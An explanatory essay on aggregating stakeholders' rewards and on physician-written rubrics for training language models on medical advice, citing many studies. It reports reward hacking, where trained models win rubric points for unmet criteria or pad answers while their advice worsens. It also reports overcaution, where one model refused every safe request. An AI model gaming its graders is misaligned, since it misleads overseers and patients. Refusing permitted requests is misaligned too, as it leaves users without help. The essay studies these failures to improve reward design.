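Suppose an agent will control a patient's pain relief after surgery. The surgeon and the nurse want the patient alert enough to be examined and get out of bed, while the patient mainly wants the pain to stop. Each scores three policies from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Surgeon | Nurse | Patient | Average | Lowest score |
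| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low dose | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Medium dose | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| High dose | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.0 | 3 |

- Averaging the scores selects the high dose.
- A majority vote selects the low dose, because the surgeon and the nurse both prefer it to either alternative.
- Protecting whoever does worst selects the medium dose.
- Keeping the rewards separate selects nothing yet. It shows that two people want the low dose and one wants the high dose, and somebody still has to choose.

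Averaging assumes that a point means the same to everyone. If the patient had scored the options 0, 2.5 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, their preferences would be the same, but the low dose would have the highest average. The problem remains when practitioners learn rewards from comparisons. With the Bradley–Terry model, a person who answers more consistently gets larger differences in reward, so a hesitant patient could count for less than a confident surgeon.

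Another limitation of giving people different weights, as PiPrO does, is that no set of weights can select the medium dose, for the same reason that no weighted sum could select the nurse's preferred policy in the earlier drug example.

A majority vote doesn't depend on anyone's scale, but it ignores how strongly people feel, and here it leaves the patient with the worst possible score. The result also depends on who votes. If the patient's partner joined and agreed with the patient, the low and high doses would tie. With other preferences, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no reward function can represent that.

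The rule that protects the worst-off person also depends on how the scores are scaled. If the patient's scores are halved, it selects the high dose. A milder version considers only doses that give everyone at least a minimum score, then picks the one with the highest average. It selects the high dose if the minimum is 3 and the medium dose if it is 4.

Separate rewards work best when people don't have to share a policy. If the three columns represented three patients, two could have the low dose and one the high dose, and nobody would score below 7. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* (Liew, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for people recovering from conditions such as stroke. Each patient and clinician would choose the reward terms, weights and limits together, see the predicted results and adjust the plan. But separate rewards can't settle who gets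 a scarce resource, such as the last intensive care bed.

Templin and colleagues also describe methods that find several treatments with nearly equal expected reward and leave the final choice to the clinician or patient. They point out that these methods never offer a treatment that scores clearly worse. If the reward is survival, a patient who would accept a clearly lower chance of survival for more comfort won't be offered the more comfortable treatment.

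### Who makes the ethical choices

Data can show how much a high dose slows a patient's breathing or how well a model predicts the patient's answers, but not whether the nurse's convenience should count against the patient's pain, how low anyone's score may fall, or whether a patient may refuse what the surgeon recommends. Nor can it show whether the surgeon's score should count as a separate vote or only as evidence of what is good for the patient.

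In the medical projects above, researchers and clinicians mostly made these choices, and often recorded them as technical details. IntelliLung's rule for counting deaths appears in the definition of a variable, and PiPrO leaves the balance between patients and physicians to an algorithm. The maternal health and Ethiopian projects gave the charity or ministry in charge a larger role, at least in principle, but those bodies aren't the patients either. A hospital could show patients' representatives a table like the one for pain relief and ask which rule to use before anyone trains an agent. The same question comes up when physicians write the rubrics that score a language model's medical advice.

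## Experts who write scoring rubrics for language models

Doctors who help train a language model usually leave the code to others and write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer with points attached. Lawyers, financial analysts and copywriters write rubrics in their own fields. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but no such test exists for medical advice, so a rubric takes its place.

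The language model is the agent, and a complete answer is a trajectory. Training usually repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A program turns the points into a reward for each answer.
4. The learning algorithm makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

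### Scoring a medical answer

A common formula divides the points an answer earns by the most it could earn:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative points describe faults. A result below 0 counts as 0.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting too fast can cause harm. GPT-4o wrote the rubric from that reference answer.

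Suppose one answer recommends all 780 mEq and discusses the patient's results at length. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains why in a sentence, without any calculation.

| Criterion | Points | Full dose, long answer | Safe dose, short answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
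| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 available | 9 | 9 |

Both answers get a reward of 9/22, or 0.41, although the long one recommends five times the safe dose. The fourth criterion has two parts, and a careless judge might credit the long answer for meeting only the first, which would raise its reward to 0.55 and rank it above the other answer.

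The points are weights, and they raise the same problem as the driver's minutes and hard stops. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with labels that have fixed values: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these values, the short answer scores higher, 0.49 to 0.38. Both scales look reasonable, but a doctor who called both the formula and the safe dose "essential" has not said that getting one right makes up for missing the other.

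Weights may matter less on average than in a case like this. When Gunjal and colleagues weighted every criterion equally, the trained model scored 38.8% on a medical test, compared with 37.2% when the labels set the weights. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

Whoever sets a rubric's points also needs to know what the points mean. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two generations of one model family graded the importance of 171 omissions from clinical notes. Their grades agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). One model graded 52 omissions "supporting", and the other graded 37 of those "critical". Two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 when given written definitions of the grades. Doctors might disagree less than these models did, but definitions would take them little effort.

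### Rule-Based Rewards

An earlier OpenAI project shows why a laboratory might prefer written criteria to annotators' rankings. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes asking people to rank answers according to a policy on unsafe requests. For messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the US.

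A bigger problem was that the researchers' instructions called for varied answers to each request but didn't specify how many answers to safe requests should be refusals. Only a third of the safe requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The first model trained on these rankings refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had to add bad refusals to the data and train again.

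Their alternative was to split the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R_helpful comes from a separate model of what users find helpful. A program fits the weights to rankings that follow from the policy, much as Shi and Knox fit weights to an expert's comparisons. Setting the weights by hand generally led to more needless refusals.

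In a human evaluation, 97% of the resulting model's answers were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97% of the safe requests. For a model trained on the corrected rankings, 100% of answers were free of disallowed content, but it answered only 85% of the safe requests. The evaluators were members of the research team who knew the policy well. The method also started from a policy that stakeholders had supposedly already agreed on, so the study tested ways to convey a decision without addressing how stakeholders could reach it.

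### How far physicians agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies rubrics to medical advice. It has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one, about 48,000 criteria in total. According to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), it also has 34 high-impact criteria that several physicians validated, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

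OpenAI compared the judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 60,896 examples. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third. So the judge disagrees with doctors about as much as they disagree with each other, which is less reassuring if doctors often disagree.

Physicians agreed only moderately in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where three of them each chose the better of two answers to 7,034 medical questions. They were unanimous on 55% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance, and their kappa was 0.47. Two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average, while physicians matched the original users' preferences only 60% to 64% of the time. *ClinAlign* used the physicians' majority vote, which overrides users' preferences where the two differ.

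Agreement also depends on what the experts judge. When experts rated answers from a maternal health assistant in *MATRI* (2026), their weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness but 0.14 for communication, which covers tone, clarity and alarmism. A rubric for tone may therefore mostly reflect its writer's taste.

### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Because doctors' time is expensive, several teams have tested whether a language model can write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using either the physicians' rubrics or ones a language model had written. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each of their questions. One physician then proposed corrections, and a second had to approve them. The team also worked with physicians to condense the edited rubrics into 119 reusable principles that GPT-5.1 could use to write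 new rubrics.

| Study | Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Drafted by GPT-5.1, edited by physicians | 51.0% |
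| Lyu and colleagues | Written by GPT-5.1 from the principles | 51.1% |

The two studies trained different models, so scores can be compared only within each study. Neither shows that physicians have to write each rubric themselves, but both suggest that a model writes better rubrics when it has expert knowledge to work from, such as a reference answer or a set of principles. Even GPT-5.1's drafts drew on expert knowledge, because the model was told which answer the physicians preferred. An expert who finds criteria hard to write could therefore write a good answer and let a model turn it into criteria.

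The physicians' edits did not help on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, where the model trained on edited rubrics scored 81.7% and the model trained on unedited drafts scored 85.3%. The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the project, or about five minutes per question.

Without expert input, models tend to miss what matters. *RubricBench* (2026) tested them on 1,147 pairs of answers with human-written rubrics, and found that they favoured tangential details over core requirements. In *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that models wrote without examples or retrieved material shared little wording with human-written ones and were only moderately similar in meaning. Newer methods are narrowing the gap. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then adds and removes criteria. Its scores matched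 those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best earlier method's did. All of this work uses experts' rubrics as the standard of comparison, so it can't show that a model's rubric is better than an expert's.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can satisfy a rubric without giving better advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one. Three more advanced models then checked the judge's verdicts.

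With the weak judge, the trained model increasingly earned points for criteria it had not met. All three checkers rejected 39% of the medical criteria the judge had newly credited at first, and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, at 33%, was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge in training and in their main evaluation, so some of the gains they measured may come from errors like these.

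A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three advanced models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. When they used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had changed their ratings as follows:

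| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mix of criteria causes the problem. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 9% was on criteria that reward it for being correct or avoiding something. Language models had generated these rubrics, but HealthBench's physicians also put 76% of the weight on inclusion. Experts can list what a good answer should contain more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. The evidence that the mix is responsible is a correlation, though, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting.

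*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on adding up the points. The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. The model's score on the criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in text.

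The researchers showed that the incentive was detectable before training. They made small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. This test resembles the check for loopholes that Knox and colleagues suggest, and a practitioner could run it on any rubric.

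Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the lost score, but grouping the criteria recovered some of it. In the paper's method, ProRubric, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the bicarbonate example, one group could hold the three criteria about a safe dose, worth 10 points, and another the four about the calculation, worth 13. The short answer then gets 10/23, or 0.43, and the full-dose answer gets 0. If the judge again overlooks the missing lower dose, the full-dose answer gets 13/23, or 0.57, and outscores the short answer, because the points from each group are still added together.

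With ProRubric, the score on the consensus criteria was 36.8, better than 26.0 but far below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also depends on the subject. For writing and general dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the models trained on ordinary rubrics. In both studies, language models rather than doctors measured the decline in medicine, so its size is uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three models' verdicts on single criteria with those of human experts, and found about as much agreement as other studies report between experts. The decline itself is more certain than its size, since both studies found it with judges from more than one company.

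### Revising rubrics during training

A rubric can also wear out. Once nearly every answer meets a criterion, it no longer separates good answers from bad. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, therefore train a second version of the model to write new rubrics at every step. It earns reward for rubrics that do four things:

- separate the current answers
- cover different qualities
- resemble the physicians' rubric
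- help the model to improve its answers, as measured by the physicians' rubric.

On the hardest HealthBench conversations, a model trained this way earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for one trained on the physicians' fixed rubrics. The method still needs physicians, because two of its four rewards depend on their rubrics. Without any physician rubrics, the model scored 34.0% on HealthBench, but its score on a second medical test fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%. With the rubrics, its score on the second test rose to 60.5%. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same judge for training and evaluation.

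*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that revising the rubric and the model together risks feedback loops and gradual drift in the criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) may be an example. In one of its tests, the share of criteria that checked correctness fell from 26.0% to 9.7% during training, although the paper treats the later rubrics as an improvement.

The doctors who approved the original rubric won't see the thousands of later versions, so the practitioner can keep the original out of training and use it to test the model at intervals. A second judge also helps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers as much.

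### Hiring experts

AI companies often find experts through intermediaries. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports for CNN that tens of thousands of experts work with one intermediary, Mercor. One is Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She writes questions based on real cases, from both the patient's and the doctor's point of view, and corrects the model's answers when they are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Experts consult others in their field to create a rubric, then use it to grade the model's answers.

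Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to the Swedish news article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. Lyu and colleagues paid their physicians $24 an hour. Running the judge can be far cheaper than hiring people. *Autorubric* (2026) spent about $12 on it in a small training run with expert-curated criteria.

The experts may know little about the system they help train. The Chinese news article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a copywriter who uses the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

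One worker's account can't show how common this is, but the secrecy could make the criteria worse. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that what a reward should favour depends on the application and its policies. Lyu and colleagues use different principles depending on whether the user is a professional, how urgent the case is and what the task is. A doctor who doesn't know whether nurses or worried parents will read the answers has to guess how much to explain. Katya also doesn't mention being shown how a model behaved after training on her criteria, so she may have had no chance to notice a loophole.

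### What resists listing

The best argument for rubrics is that experts can write and read them in their own language. A doctor can object to one criterion without understanding the learning algorithm. Rubrics also help the model that judges the answers. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest improved most.

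The argument against rubrics is that a good answer may be more than a list of good features. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules suit refusals better than tasks such as writing a high-quality essay. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge was tested on choosing the better answer. Across three tests, it averaged 87.0 with no rubric and 78.5 when it wrote its own criteria first. Criteria learned with the paper's method raised the average to 87.2, about the same as with no rubric. Bad criteria can therefore be worse than none, and *RubricArmor* (2026) shows how easily a model writes them. In one of its examples, the rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer can add a false statement and still get full reward.

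One compromise is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score. This was Gunjal and colleagues' most successful method, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it recovered nearly 40% of the lost score on the consensus criteria. But the expert can no longer see how many points each criterion was worth, so a doctor who disagrees with a score cannot dispute the points for a particular criterion.
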